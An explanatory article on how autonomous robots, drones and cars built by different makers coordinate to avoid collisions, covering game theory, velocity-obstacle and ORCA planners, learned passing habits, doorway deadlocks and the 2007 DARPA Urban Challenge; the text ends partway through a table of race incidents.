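# How separately built autonomous systems avoid collisions without recognising each other as machines

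## The coordination problem when two machines meet

Driverless cars, delivery robots, uncrewed ships, drones and satellites all carry software to avoid collisions. As these machines become more common, the obstacle is sometimes another autonomous machine from a different maker. Separately built systems are those that different organisations designed or trained without agreeing on how their products would treat each other. Two such systems often cannot exchange messages, and each may have no information about how the other works, but they must still choose compatible actions. Testing has mostly overlooked these encounters. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes standard methods as placing a single vehicle among pre-programmed traffic, which misses failures that arise only between independent vehicles.

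In the simplest case, two delivery robots from different companies roll toward each other down the middle of a corridor. They pass if each moves to its own right or each moves to its own left. If one moves right and the other left, they end up facing each other on the same side of the corridor. Neither side has any advantage over the other. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each party does best if the two choices fit together, and more than one combination fits.

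### Passing in a corridor and taking turns at a door

Each cell below gives robot A's payoff first and robot B's second.

| | B moves right | B moves left |
|---|---|---|
| A moves right | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A moves left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses the same table for two people who want to dine together and must each pick a restaurant without talking. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which neither party gains by changing alone. The robots have two equilibria in pure strategies, which involve no randomness. Both go right, or both go left. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each robot picks a side at random with equal odds, and they block each other half the time. This equilibrium is fragile because if B goes right even 51 times in 100, A's best reply is to go right every time.

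Game theory alone does not predict which of several equilibria will occur (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026, *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*), so it does not single out one of the three in the restaurant game. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to derive a single answer from rationality, and under their theory, both diners should randomise. Anything that gets people to the same restaurant more reliably than randomising must come from outside the payoff table.

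Now let the corridor narrow to a doorway that admits one robot at a time, so that each must go or yield.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| A yields | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each robot gets a payoff of 2 for going first and 1 for going second. If both yield, they deadlock, each waiting for the other, and if both go, they collide. This is a version of chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses. In textbook chicken, two drivers who both swerve do tolerably well, whereas two robots that both yield make no progress. The robots' game has two pure equilibria, A first or B first, and each robot prefers the one in which it goes first.

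Suppose B goes with probability q. A's average payoff is then −10q + 2(1 − q) for going and q for yielding. In the mixed equilibrium these are equal, which gives q = 2/13, about 15%. When both robots randomise at that rate, one passes smoothly before the other in 26% of meetings, they deadlock in 72%, and they collide in a little over 2%. A worse payoff for crashing makes deadlock more common. At −100 instead of −10, q falls to about 2% and the robots deadlock in 96% of meetings.

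Two copies of one deterministic program can pass each other in the open corridor because both move to their own right or both to their own left. At the doorway, one must go and the other must yield, but two copies with the same view of the situation will both go or both yield. They need symmetry breaking, which is anything that gives two similarly placed parties different roles, such as a rule, a position, an identification number or a random draw.

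### How a shared bias can stand in for a model of the partner

Suppose each robot moves right with probability p, independently of the other. They pass if both go right, which has probability p², or if both go left, which has probability (1 − p)². The chance of passing safely is therefore

p² + (1 − p)².

The chance of passing is 50% at p = 0.5, 82% at 0.9 and 98% at 0.99. If a blocked pair tries again with the same odds, the average number of attempts falls from 2 to 1.22 to 1.02. The calculation doesn't depend on what either robot believes about the other, so habit alone is enough if both robots' habits favour the same choice.

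*A Mathematical Model for the Behavior of Pedestrians*, by the physicist Dirk Helbing, applies this rule to human walkers. When the two ways round are about equally long, a walker goes right with a fixed probability and left otherwise. People also show such leanings in choices that don't involve movement. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked an informal sample to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching an unseen partner. Nothing about a coin makes heads the better answer, but 36 people said heads and 6 said tails, so two respondents drawn at random would match about 75% of the time.

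The formula assumes that neither party reacts to the other during the manoeuvre, but real walkers do. Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, tracked forty volunteers in a corridor 1.75 metres wide. People slightly preferred the right when walking round someone who stood still in the middle, and the preference was markedly stronger when two people walked toward each other. Mutual adjustment between people can therefore strengthen a weak bias, so a formula based on independent choice understates how well a shared bias works for them.

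At the doorway a shared bias achieves much less. If each robot goes with probability q, exactly one goes with probability 2q(1 − q), which never exceeds one half. A stronger shared bias lowers that probability, to 18% at q = 0.9. A shared rule based on some difference between the robots, such as "the robot already nearer the door goes first", helps more. A traffic light creates such a difference artificially. If a signal picks one robot at random and both obey it, each averages 1.5 in the table above, compared with 0.15 when they randomise separately. Robert Aumann called this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium, because a common signal links the two choices.

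### Recognition, and four ways to represent the other party

A robot that reliably passes on the right only needs to detect that something is approaching, without identifying it. Recognition also requires identifying the other party as an autonomous machine and using that fact to predict its behaviour. A laser scanner that reports a box-shaped object approaching at walking pace has only detected it. Even correctly labelling the object "delivery robot" is not recognition if the robot would have made the same prediction for a person with a trolley.

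Collision-avoidance software can represent the other party in roughly four ways, which differ in how much they assume. The simplest treats it as a moving object and projects its current position and speed a few seconds ahead. This basic form of motion prediction fails as soon as the object swerves in response. Software can also treat the other party as a rule-follower and assume it will keep right or give way where the rules require. This allows prediction further ahead, but it depends on the other side having the same rule and interpreting the situation the same way.

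A third option is to represent the other party as a typical road user, using statistics on what traffic in that position has done before. In fictitious play, a closely related learning model from game theory, each player counts how often opponents have taken each action and plays the best reply to those frequencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as mechanical statistical inference, with no reasoning about the reasoning of others. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer objected that such a player treats its opponents as fixed when they are adjusting too, and so misses even a simple alternating pattern. The most demanding option is to represent the other party as a reasoning agent that has goals and is itself predicting what the first machine will do.

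None of the four amounts to recognition by itself. A driverless car could treat every approaching vehicle as a reasoning agent and still assume that the agent is a human driver. Engineers could also have a car keep separate statistics for a rival company's vehicles, which would count as recognition even though it involves no model of reasoning.

### Focal points and mutual expectations

The classical theory of coordination begins with reasoning agents. Schelling's example is a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each will go where they expect the other to go, so they need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. A focal point is an option that stands out enough for parties who cannot communicate to all choose it. When Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York with no prior arrangement, more than half chose Grand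 Central Station and nearly all chose noon.

An option stands out partly because it is the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven respondents went to the house and met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

Focal points also work where interests partly conflict, as they do at the doorway. In one of Schelling's games, one player holds a sheet marked with an X and the other a blank sheet. Each may leave the sheet as it is or change it, and they win only if exactly one X remains, with $3 for its holder and $2 for the other. Eighteen of 22 holders of the X left it alone, and 14 of 19 holders of the blank left theirs blank, accepting the smaller prize. The existing state of the paper had assigned the roles. Schelling's samples were small and, by his own description, unscientific, but the players did clearly better than chance. (Aharon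 and colleagues found focal points in language models as well, though not always the human ones.)

The philosopher David Lewis built an account of convention on this foundation in 1969. He held that a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform so long as nearly all the others do. The parties must also rank the possible outcomes in much the same way, and some other regularity could have worked equally well. All of this must be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *The Economics of Convention*, the economist Young (1996) writes that without conventions, two drivers would have to get out of their cars at every meeting and negotiate who takes which side.

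Two robots programmed always to steer right meet Lewis's first condition, but perhaps none of his conditions about expectation. By his definition they have no convention, however smoothly they pass. Some philosophers think this definition is too strict. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people who believe on religious grounds that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, because it is arbitrary whether or not anyone realises it. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have criticised the common-knowledge condition. For machines, it is more practical to define a convention loosely, as a regular way of solving a recurring coordination game, whatever goes on inside the parties.

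Margaret Gilbert objected to focal points, pointing out that an option's prominence gives no reason to choose it, since nothing guarantees that the other party will. This is a serious difficulty for two perfect reasoners, but not for a robot with a built-in bias, because it does not need a reason to choose.

### Conventions that arise without expectations

Biologists reached a similar result for animals that fight over food and territory. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) supposed that each contestant can either escalate or display and retreat if challenged. A contestant gains V by winning and loses D if injured. When D is greater than V and nothing distinguishes the contestants, the evolutionarily stable strategy is to escalate with probability V/D. With V = 2 and D = 10, each animal escalates a fifth of the time, 4% of contests become real fights, and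 the average payoff is 0.8.

Now suppose one animal discovers the resource and the other arrives later, a difference that affects neither the value of the prize nor the chance of winning a fight. The rule "escalate if you came first, retreat if you came second" is now stable, and it produces no fights and an average return of 1. The opposite rule, under which the discoverer retreats, is just as stable in the model, so the ownership rule is arbitrary in Lewis's sense. No animal needs to expect anything of its opponent, because selection has removed the lines that behaved otherwise. But each animal does need to know which role it occupies, and Maynard Smith and Parker found that escalated fights reappear when that information is imperfect. The equivalent at the doorway would be two robots, each with sensor readings indicating that it arrived first.

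Learning can take the place of natural selection. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models many players who meet repeatedly in changing pairs. Each player has incomplete information about what others did in the past, plays the best reply to that information, and occasionally makes a mistake. The players have no common knowledge and very little rationality. When mistakes are rare enough, the population typically spends almost all its time in one equilibrium in the long run.

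*A Mathematical Model for Behavioral Changes by Pair Interactions* models the corridor case. Walkers receive a bonus A when they choose the same side as the person they meet. They tend to copy whichever side is doing better, and they also switch at random at a rate W. When W is greater than A/4, the population stays evenly split. Below that threshold, the even split becomes unstable and a randomly determined side gains a majority share of (1 + √(1 − 4W/A))/2. At W = A/20, the majority share is about 95%, and by the shared-bias formula two walkers then pass at the first attempt in 90% of meetings.

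Observations of pedestrians are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010) reports that pedestrian lanes in continental Europe tend to form on the right, while people in Japan and Korea reportedly walk on the left. Moussaïd and colleagues add that walkers in some areas of Great Britain keep right although cars there drive on the left, so they cannot simply have copied the traffic. They suggest looking for side preferences in densely populated places with no cars, but did not carry out this test in their study.

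Philosophers disagree about how much these models explain. Brian Skyrms holds that the convention a population ends up with is "a matter of chance, not of salience". Robert Sugden replies that learning from precedent still depends on salience, because the same precedent can be extended to new cases in more than one way. Suppose two robots have always met in a corridor with windows along one wall, and the northbound robot has always passed on the window side, which is also its right. In a new building, the windows are on the other wall. One robot's software has stored the pattern as "keep right" and the other's as "northbound traffic takes the window side". Both rules fit the robots' shared history perfectly, but the robots now block each other. On Sugden's view, the parties can learn a convention from experience only if they already sort experience in the same way.

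The evolutionary models show that coordination does not need recognition, at least for games that recur often enough for habits to form. The parties in these models settle on matching behaviour without representing each other at all. Lewis's account is stricter, but it does not require recognition either. A driver can expect everyone on the road to keep right without having an opinion on whether "everyone" includes machines. Sugden's argument instead requires the two systems to divide up situations in similar ways, which separately built machines may or may not do.

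The case for recognising the other party as a machine is stronger where no habit exists yet. Schelling remarked that a focal point can depend on "who the parties are and what they know about each other". If an option is obvious to people but not to a machine, knowing which of the two is coming could matter a good deal.

### Where the fit can come from

Separately built machines therefore have several possible sources of compatible behaviour. They do not all work in both games.

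| Source of fit | Passing left or right | Going or yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules | Work if both systems have the same rule | Work if the rule assigns roles and both read the roles alike |
| Similar algorithms | Work, since like choices match | Fail alone: both go or both yield |
| Similar training data | Give a shared bias | Help only if the data contain a rule for taking turns |
| Differences of position | Help when the robots are already off-centre | Help when both can see who is nearer or earlier |
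| Random choice | Succeeds half the time per attempt | Succeeds at most half the time per attempt, with some risk of collision |
| One side does all the avoiding | Works if the other holds its course | Works if the other goes |

These methods all rely on what a machine can observe from outside or what its makers built into it beforehand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a situation in which each player submits a program that takes the opponent's source code as input, and no player could do better by submitting a different program. Two robots in a corridor cannot read each other's code, so neither can make its choice depend on how the other will decide.

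## Mobile robots that each make half of the correction

One family of avoidance methods needs only the other robot's position and speed, which a small robot's sensors can measure. Later methods in this family use reciprocal avoidance, in which each robot makes part of the correction and assumes that the other will make the rest. In open space, this usually resolves the left/right game from the previous section without the robots exchanging messages or recognising each other as machines, but it helps much less when two robots meet at a doorway.

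### The velocity obstacle

These methods start from the velocity obstacle, which Fiorini and Shiller (1995), in *Robot Motion Planning Among Moving Obstacles*, defined as the set of velocities that would make a robot collide with a moving obstacle. In their fuller account, *Motion planning in dynamic environments using velocity obstacles* (1998), the robot chooses a velocity outside that set, using only current positions and velocities. The calculation assumes that the obstacle will keep its current velocity. Navigators have used the same construction in ports since at least 1903.

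Suppose robot A drives east and robot B drives west, each at 1 m/s. Both are discs with a radius of 0.5 m. They are 10 m apart, and B's path runs 0.2 m north of A's, so each has the other slightly to its left. They collide if their centres come within 1 m of each other, which happens after about 4.5 seconds on their present courses.

Whether the robots collide depends on their relative velocity, A's velocity minus B's, which is 2 m/s due east. They will collide if it points anywhere from 4.6° to the right of due east to 6.9° to the left. These directions form a cone, and adding B's velocity to every point in the cone gives A's velocity obstacle. The right-hand edge is nearer, since reaching it takes a change of 0.16 m/s, compared with 0.24 m/s for the left-hand edge. As a rough check, the robots draw level in about five seconds and need 0.8 m more sideways separation by then, or 0.16 m per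 second.

Planners often count only collisions within a fixed horizon, here 10 seconds. This cuts the tip off the cone, because robots approaching each other very slowly would take longer than that to collide. The collision in the example falls well within the horizon, so the cut-off does not change the numbers.

### Why two careful robots weave

The method works well for A if B is a trolley rolling across the floor, but not if B uses the method too. A and B both swerve right at 0.16 m/s, which gives twice the sideways motion they need. At the next planning cycle, each measures that the other is already moving aside and calculates that driving straight on is safe again. Both return to their old courses, which lead to a collision, so they swerve again.

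Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha (2008), in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, traced this weaving to a symmetry in the geometry. If B's new velocity is safe given A's old one, then A's old velocity is safe given B's new one, so A can go back to it. The robots weave even if both chose the same side at the start. Van den Berg and colleagues distinguish this from "reciprocal dances", the corridor problem in which the two parties disagree about the side. In the example, each robot still drifts sideways at an average of 0.08 m/s, so the pair would still narrowly pass each other. When twelve simulated agents changed places across a circle, the same method produced chaotic paths.

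More reasoning about the partner does not necessarily help. In an earlier proposal, Kluge and Prassler's recursive velocity obstacles, each robot worked out what the other would do, given what the other expected of it, and so on for several levels. In the example, a robot that expects B to go straight should swerve, one that expects B to swerve should go straight, and one that expects B to expect it to swerve should swerve again. Van den Berg and colleagues point out that the answer alternates between odd and even levels and may never converge.

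### Halving the correction

Their fix is for each robot to adopt the average of its current velocity and a velocity outside the velocity obstacle, rather than the outside velocity itself. The cone keeps its shape, but its tip moves from B's velocity to the midpoint between A's and B's velocities. In the example the midpoint is zero, because the two velocities are equal and opposite. A's nearest safe choice is now 0.08 m/s to the right, and by the same calculation so is B's.

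If the smallest change that lets A escape is to add w to its velocity, then B's is to subtract w, so two robots that each make their smallest change pass on the same side. In the example, A shifts south and B shifts north, each to its own right. The robots also stop weaving, because when A adds w and B subtracts it, the midpoint between their velocities stays fixed, and so does the cone. The old course is therefore still forbidden at the next cycle.

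This proof has each robot pick the safe velocity closest to its *current* velocity, but the working planner aims for the one closest to the robot's *preferred* velocity, which usually points straight toward its goal. When a robot is off its preferred course, these two choices can lie on different sides of the cone, and the same-side result no longer applies.

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA, closes that gap. Van den Berg, Guy, Lin and Manocha published it in 2011. It separates the choice of side from the choice of velocity. Let **u** be the smallest change to the relative velocity that reaches the edge of the velocity obstacle, and let **n** be the direction pointing outward at that edge. Both robots calculate **u** from the current velocities. Robot A may then take any velocity **v** for which

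(**v** − (**v**_A + **u**/2)) · **n** ≥ 0.

This is a half-plane, the region on one side of a straight line. Robot B gets the matching half-plane, with −**u**/2 in place of **u**/2 and −**n** in place of **n**. Each robot then picks the permitted velocity closest to its preferred velocity.

In the example, **u** is 0.16 m/s, almost entirely sideways. A satisfies its constraint by keeping a forward speed of 1 m/s and drifting right at 0.08 m/s. A could also halve both speeds, or stop, and B would still avoid it as long as B made its half of the change. A robot with several neighbours has one half-plane for each, and finding the best velocity in their overlap is a small linear program, which a computer solves very quickly.

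### When the shares do not add up to one

Van den Berg and colleagues allow unequal shares, for instance when one robot has priority. Robot A makes a fraction *a* of the correction and robot B a fraction *b*, and the proof requires *a* and *b* to add up to one. Separately built robots might use different values for these fractions, and a partner that does not react has a share of zero.

Each robot replans several times a second. In each cycle, both robots measure how much sideways speed is still missing and add their own share of it, so the missing amount is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. The table gives the sideways speeds of the two robots in the example, in m/s, ignoring the small change in the speed they need as they get closer. "Full" is a robot that uses the plain velocity obstacle and "half" is one that uses ORCA.

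| Pair | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 0.08 + 0.08 | 0.08 + 0.08 | 0.08 + 0.08 | 0.08 + 0.08 | Correct at once |
| Half and no reaction | 0.08 + 0 | 0.12 + 0 | 0.14 + 0 | 0.15 + 0 | Approaches 0.16 |
| Full and no reaction | 0.16 + 0 | 0.16 + 0 | 0.16 + 0 | 0.16 + 0 | Correct at once |
| Full and half | 0.16 + 0.08 | 0.08 + 0.04 | 0.12 + 0.06 | 0.10 + 0.05 | Wobbles, then settles near 0.11 + 0.05 |
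| Full and full | 0.16 + 0.16 | 0 + 0 | 0.16 + 0.16 | 0 + 0 | Weaves indefinitely |

In the second row, B drives straight on. If A corrected only once, it would be 0.4 m further to the side when they drew level. Their centres would be 0.6 m apart, and the discs would overlap by 0.4 m. Each further correction halves the overlap. Van den Berg and colleagues used a time step of 0.25 seconds in one of their simulations. At that rate A makes about twenty corrections in five seconds, which leaves almost no overlap. But a robot that first detects the other half a second before contact has time for only two corrections, and a quarter of the original overlap would remain even if it could move sideways fast enough.

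So two robots that meet slowly in open space can disagree a lot about their shares of the correction and still avoid a collision, as long as both correct toward the same side and their shares add up to less than two.

The reciprocal planner can also treat objects that do not react separately, using the full cone for them and the halved cone for other agents. In one simulation, eleven agents cross a street while a car drives along it without reacting, and the agents that cannot cross in front of the car wait. The planner therefore needs information, or an assumption, about whether each partner will react. This distinction is much coarser than recognising a machine, because a pedestrian, a dog and a rival company's robot all fall into the same class.

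### Head-on with no offset

Without the 0.2 m offset, the robots face each other exactly. The cone is symmetrical about A's course, and both of its edges are 0.2 m/s away. Each robot must change its velocity by 0.1 m/s, but the geometry no longer determines the direction. A shared rule for ties, such as "go right", still gets them past each other. If A's program breaks ties to the right and B's to the left, both drift south at 0.1 m/s. Their relative velocity has not changed, so they are tied again at the next cycle.

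Real sensors seldom report an exact tie, but their errors can put the two robots' estimates of the offset on opposite sides of zero, so that the robots disagree about which side to pass on. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the robots disagree in about 4% of meetings when the true offset is 0.2 m, and in half of them when it is zero. Errors that change from cycle to cycle give the robots new chances to agree, but a badly calibrated sensor repeats the same error.

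ORCA has no built-in preference for one side. Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran it on random two-robot encounters, each paired with its mirror image. In passing encounters, the behaviour was left-handed in 45% of cases and right-handed in 55%. By the shared-bias formula of the previous section, two robots choosing independently with those odds would fail about half the time. ORCA robots do far better because both compute the side from the same geometry, so a small difference in position leads them to compatible choices without a shared habit.

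### What the guarantee assumes about the other robot

Under ORCA, robot A changes its velocity by at least half of **u** in the direction **n**, and robot B changes its own by at least half of **u** in the opposite direction. Together they change the relative velocity by at least **u**, which takes it out of the velocity obstacle and guarantees that the robots do not collide within the horizon.

The guarantee holds only if B's new velocity lies in B's half-plane. Both robots must also measure the positions, velocities and sizes accurately enough to get compatible values of **u**, and each must be able to adopt its new velocity almost immediately. In a crowd, at least one velocity must satisfy all of a robot's half-planes. When the earlier reciprocal planner finds no safe velocity, it chooses one by weighing the time to collision against the departure from the preferred course, and the guarantee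 no longer applies.

Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, write that the approach works as long as each agent assumes that all the others obey the same control and responsibility-sharing logic. Engineers justify the design this way, but the proof depends only on the velocity B actually takes, whatever B's reasons for taking it. A shopper pushing a trolley satisfies the condition by happening to drift to the right at 0.08 m/s, while a robot identical to A fails it if its planner has frozen. Identifying B as a machine would help A here only if it changed A's estimate of how B will move.

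An engineer can also design a system that doesn't assume the other vehicle will do its share of the avoiding. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues have each aircraft calculate how soon a neighbour could reach it if that neighbour steered for a collision as hard as its speed and acceleration limits allow. The aircraft then adjusts its own velocity to keep that time long enough. In long simulated flights, aircraft using this method made up to twice the progress toward waypoints and had half the collision rate of a baseline based on distance. Collisions still occurred, and the method needs an estimate of the other aircraft's performance.

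### Passing sides that emerged in training

By 2017 researchers were also training avoidance policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error in simulation. Chen and colleagues studied a policy called CADRL, an early example of a convention emerging without anyone having written it. Training rewarded the policy for reaching a goal quickly and penalised it for collisions. The reward did not depend on which side the agent passed on, but the training assumed that the other agent was running the same policy.

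When two CADRL agents swapped positions, each passed on the right. They still did so when their paths were slightly offset, but with a larger offset they switched sides to take the shorter path. Agents that differed in size and speed preferred to pass on the left. Chen and colleagues report that these preferences depended largely on the network's starting values and the randomly generated training cases. Two companies could therefore use the same training method and produce robots that favour opposite sides.

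The habits did not match human ones either. A version trained with up to four agents, again with no reward for favouring a particular side, followed the right-handed rule in 90% of passing encounters. But it also tended to overtake on the right, which is the left-handed rule for overtaking.

To control the outcome, the researchers broke the symmetry by adding a small penalty whenever another agent was on the undesirable side. Policies trained to be right-handed or left-handed each behaved as intended in 98% of passing encounters. Journeys became slightly longer, with the right-handed policy taking an average of 0.31 seconds more per trip than driving straight to the goal, compared with 0.25 for plain CADRL and 0.46 for ORCA.

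In these trials, every agent in an encounter ran the same policy. If an agent running the left-handed policy met one running the right-handed policy and neither adjusted to the other, they would choose compatible sides in only about 4% of meetings. The true figure is probably higher because both would react, but neither policy was trained with such a partner.

Chen and colleagues also tested the right-handed policy around people. They put it on a wheeled robot that drove at 1.2 m/s, about walking pace, through a busy university building, where about ten people a minute came within two metres. The robot completed ten runs, and the safety driver walking behind it never had to step in. Although the policy had learned to deal with copies of itself, it worked among students and tourists, presumably because they too kept right and moved out of the way. Ten runs are too few to estimate a collision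 rate, but they show that a mistaken model of the partner need not cause trouble when the partner's behaviour happens to fit it.

### Doorways, where halving fails

If robots A and B meet in a passage too narrow for either to move aside, they can deadlock without violating the no-collision guarantee. In the worked example, the only velocities without sideways motion that satisfy A's half-plane are zero or backwards. The same is true for B, so both stop. They may then creep toward each other, at a closing speed of no more than a tenth of the remaining gap per second, but neither gets through.

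Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, survey research on how robots navigate places such as doorways, hallways and blind corners. They define a social mini-game as a situation in which every path one robot would prefer conflicts, for some length of time, with every path another would prefer, so at least one must do something other than what it would choose alone. According to the survey, symmetrically placed robots can deadlock or oscillate if nothing breaks the symmetry. People get through doorways easily because one of them slows down just enough to let the other through.

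A robot can detect this kind of symmetry on its own. The survey describes a liveness function, which measures the angle between the line joining two robots and their relative velocity. A value near zero means they are heading symmetrically for the same spot. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) presents a controller that adjusts the robots' velocities whenever the value falls below 0.3, so that one goes through before the other. The controller had no collisions and a 100% success rate in both the doorway and intersection tests.

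Detecting the symmetry does not settle which robot should slow down, though. If robots from two makers both detect the coming deadlock and both brake, they just reach it sooner.

Other recent systems settle the order through communication. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025), robots within range of one another exchange the information they need for reciprocal avoidance. When some of them get stuck, the system marks out a small grid around them and plans conflict-free paths for the whole group. This breaks the symmetry, but all the robots must take part in the same planning procedure.

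In *FACA* (Singh and Chandra, 2025), robots negotiate in ordinary English through a language model. In one example, a robot carrying a patient and a robot carrying medical equipment both claim top priority. They compare their distances to the hospital, and the one further away yields. English looks like a promising common protocol for robots from different makers, but the method assumes that the robots share information honestly and that both are equipped to hold the conversation.

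FACA also contains a convention that the robots never communicate to each other. Ordinary repulsion pushes two approaching robots straight back from each other, which can leave them at a standstill. Singh and Chandra rotate the push by ninety degrees, so that the robots circle each other as if on a roundabout. Their formula sends each robot to its own left. A robot from another maker with the rotation reversed would go to its right, into the path of the first.

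### What recent systems still need to have in common

Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *R3R*, prove that their robots never collide, whereas ORCA guarantees safety only up to its time horizon. Each robot commits to a path that ends in a manoeuvre it can continue indefinitely, such as circling on the spot, and broadcasts that path to its neighbours. Any new path must avoid the paths its neighbours have already committed to and stay within a planning radius R of the point where the robot made the plan. The radio range must equal 3R plus the minimum separation.

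Two such paths can conflict only if their starting points are within 2R plus the separation. The neighbour may have travelled up to R since it made its plan, which brings the factor to three. So when a robot makes a new plan, any robot that could cause a conflict is within radio range.

The proof depends on three conditions that separately built robots would not automatically meet. All robots must have the same minimum separation and the same radio range. Messages must arrive instantly, with no limit on their size. No two robots in radio contact may change their plans at the same moment. This last condition also breaks the symmetry, because whichever robot plans first keeps its path and the next one must plan around it.

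The simulations ran each scenario five times, with up to 128 vehicles, and no two vehicles came too close. Every vehicle reached its goal in all but the largest scenario. There, 3% did not because a group of them had deadlocked, so the guarantee of safety again did not ensure progress.

Learned systems have similar requirements. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, Koirala and Campbell (2026) train robots to send each other short coded messages whose meaning emerges during training. They assume that the robots share the same dynamics, sensors, policy architecture and communication protocol, and differ only in size, goal and current state. A robot trained elsewhere could not decode the messages, even if it received them all.

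Chandra and colleagues complain that papers in this field often don't state their assumptions about communication and cooperation. This makes it hard to compare methods, and even harder to predict what happens when robots using different methods meet.

### Groups in which some robots ignore the others

Most of the simulations described so far ran one method on every robot. Koirala and Campbell also tested mixed groups, in which two of the robots headed for their goals and ignored the other robots. The table compares their policy with the same policy without messages, and with a later version of CADRL that has access to every other robot's state. "Neither" is the remainder that did not collide or arrive. It is the closest figure here to a deadlock rate, although it may include robots that were just slow.

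| | All cooperate: collided | All cooperate: neither | Two ignore the rest: collided | Two ignore the rest: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With messages, 4 robots | 3% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Without messages, 4 robots | 69% | 0% | 64% | 0% |
| CADRL, 4 robots | 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| With messages, 8 robots | 6% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Without messages, 8 robots | 47% | 1% | 50% | 2% |
| CADRL, 8 robots | 0% | 2% | 0% | 5% |

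When two of the four robots were uncooperative, the messaging policy's collision rate rose about sixfold. Koirala and Campbell regard its 80% success rate as a sign of robustness. This is fair, given that the policy had trained only on cooperative groups, but a delivery company would find a collision in one run out of five unacceptable.

The comparison with CADRL suggests that robots don't have to communicate to avoid collisions. CADRL sends no messages but has information about all the other agents, and it had no collisions in the cooperative groups. Koirala and Campbell's robots had a 69% collision rate without messages, but they were deliberately limited to observing the position and velocity of their nearest neighbour, and did not know its size. Better sensors could have provided much of the information that the messages supplied.

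The ignoring robots in this experiment were also easy to avoid in one respect, because they did not dodge. In the four-robot groups, robots using the silent policy collided slightly less often when two of the four drove toward their goals without reacting. A robot from another maker, with its own avoidance method and preferred side, could be harder to avoid than one that does not react.

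## Driverless cars at the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge

On 3 November 2007, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars, on the streets of a disused air base in Victorville, California. Eleven full-sized robot cars shared the closed course with each other and with human-driven traffic for about six hours. They had less room to move aside than small robots on an open floor, and more rules to follow. Two of them, MIT's Talos and Cornell's Skynet, collided at low speed. Their teams then compared logs and wrote a joint account, *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008), which traces what each car's software was doing at the time.

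Each robot had to drive 60 miles in three missions while obeying the California traffic code. DARPA staff in Ford Tauruses supplied the other traffic. A chase car followed every robot, and its driver could pause the robot by radio or, in extreme cases, shut off its engine. Six robots finished. According to DARPA, Carnegie Mellon's entry, Boss, came first with a run time of just over four hours.

### A common map and no messages

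McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008) write in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications* that DARPA's challenges explicitly left out communication between vehicles. The robots did share the traffic code and a digital map, which DARPA gave every team 24 hours before the start. The map listed the lanes, the stop lines and a series of GPS points along each road. In most encounters, the robots therefore had a rule to follow, such as keeping to their lane or crossing an intersection in order of arrival. Fletcher and colleagues judge that the robots mostly drove predictably and safely.

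A common map helps only if both cars read it the same way. McBride and colleagues built XAV-250, a converted Ford pickup, and shortly before the race they replaced much of its software with MIT's. When they took it to a test site where Talos was already driving, it had serious trouble staying in its lane. MIT had drawn up the test map in one standard system of coordinates and XAV-250 used another, and in southern California the two differ by about 1.5 metres, or half a lane. Once the teams had corrected this, the two robots drove past each other without difficulty. (The episode also shows that the eleven finalists were not eleven fully separate designs, although the MIT and XAV-250 teams stopped sharing work before the qualifying rounds.)

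The map also shaped how the software represented other traffic. Beeson, O'Quin and colleagues (2008), in *Multiagent Interactions in Urban Driving*, describe a car from Austin, Texas, that reached the qualifying rounds but not the final. It tracked obstacles only inside lanes and assumed each would stay in its lane or move to one it could legally enter. Without that assumption, a slight bend in the road could make an oncoming car appear to be on a collision course. The software treated other cars as rule-followers, and Beeson and colleagues state that it made no distinction between robots and human drivers, so it did not recognise other robots as machines.

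### Seven incidents in six hours

Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions or close calls between robots. The incidents involved Talos, Skynet, XAV-250, Odin (from the team VictorTango), Caroline (CarOLO), Ben (the Ben Franklin Racing Team) and Knight Rider (the University of Central Florida).

| Time into race | Robots | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 00 | Skynet, XAV-250, Ben | Skynet overtook a stalled queue and met XAV-250, then Ben, in the oncoming lane | Officials paused robots while the others got past |
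| 1 h 30 | Ben, Knight Rider | Ben was changing lanes when officials paused Knight Rider in the lane ahead | Officials paused Ben |
| 2 h 00 | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned left across Talos's path | Talos braked hard and officials paused both |
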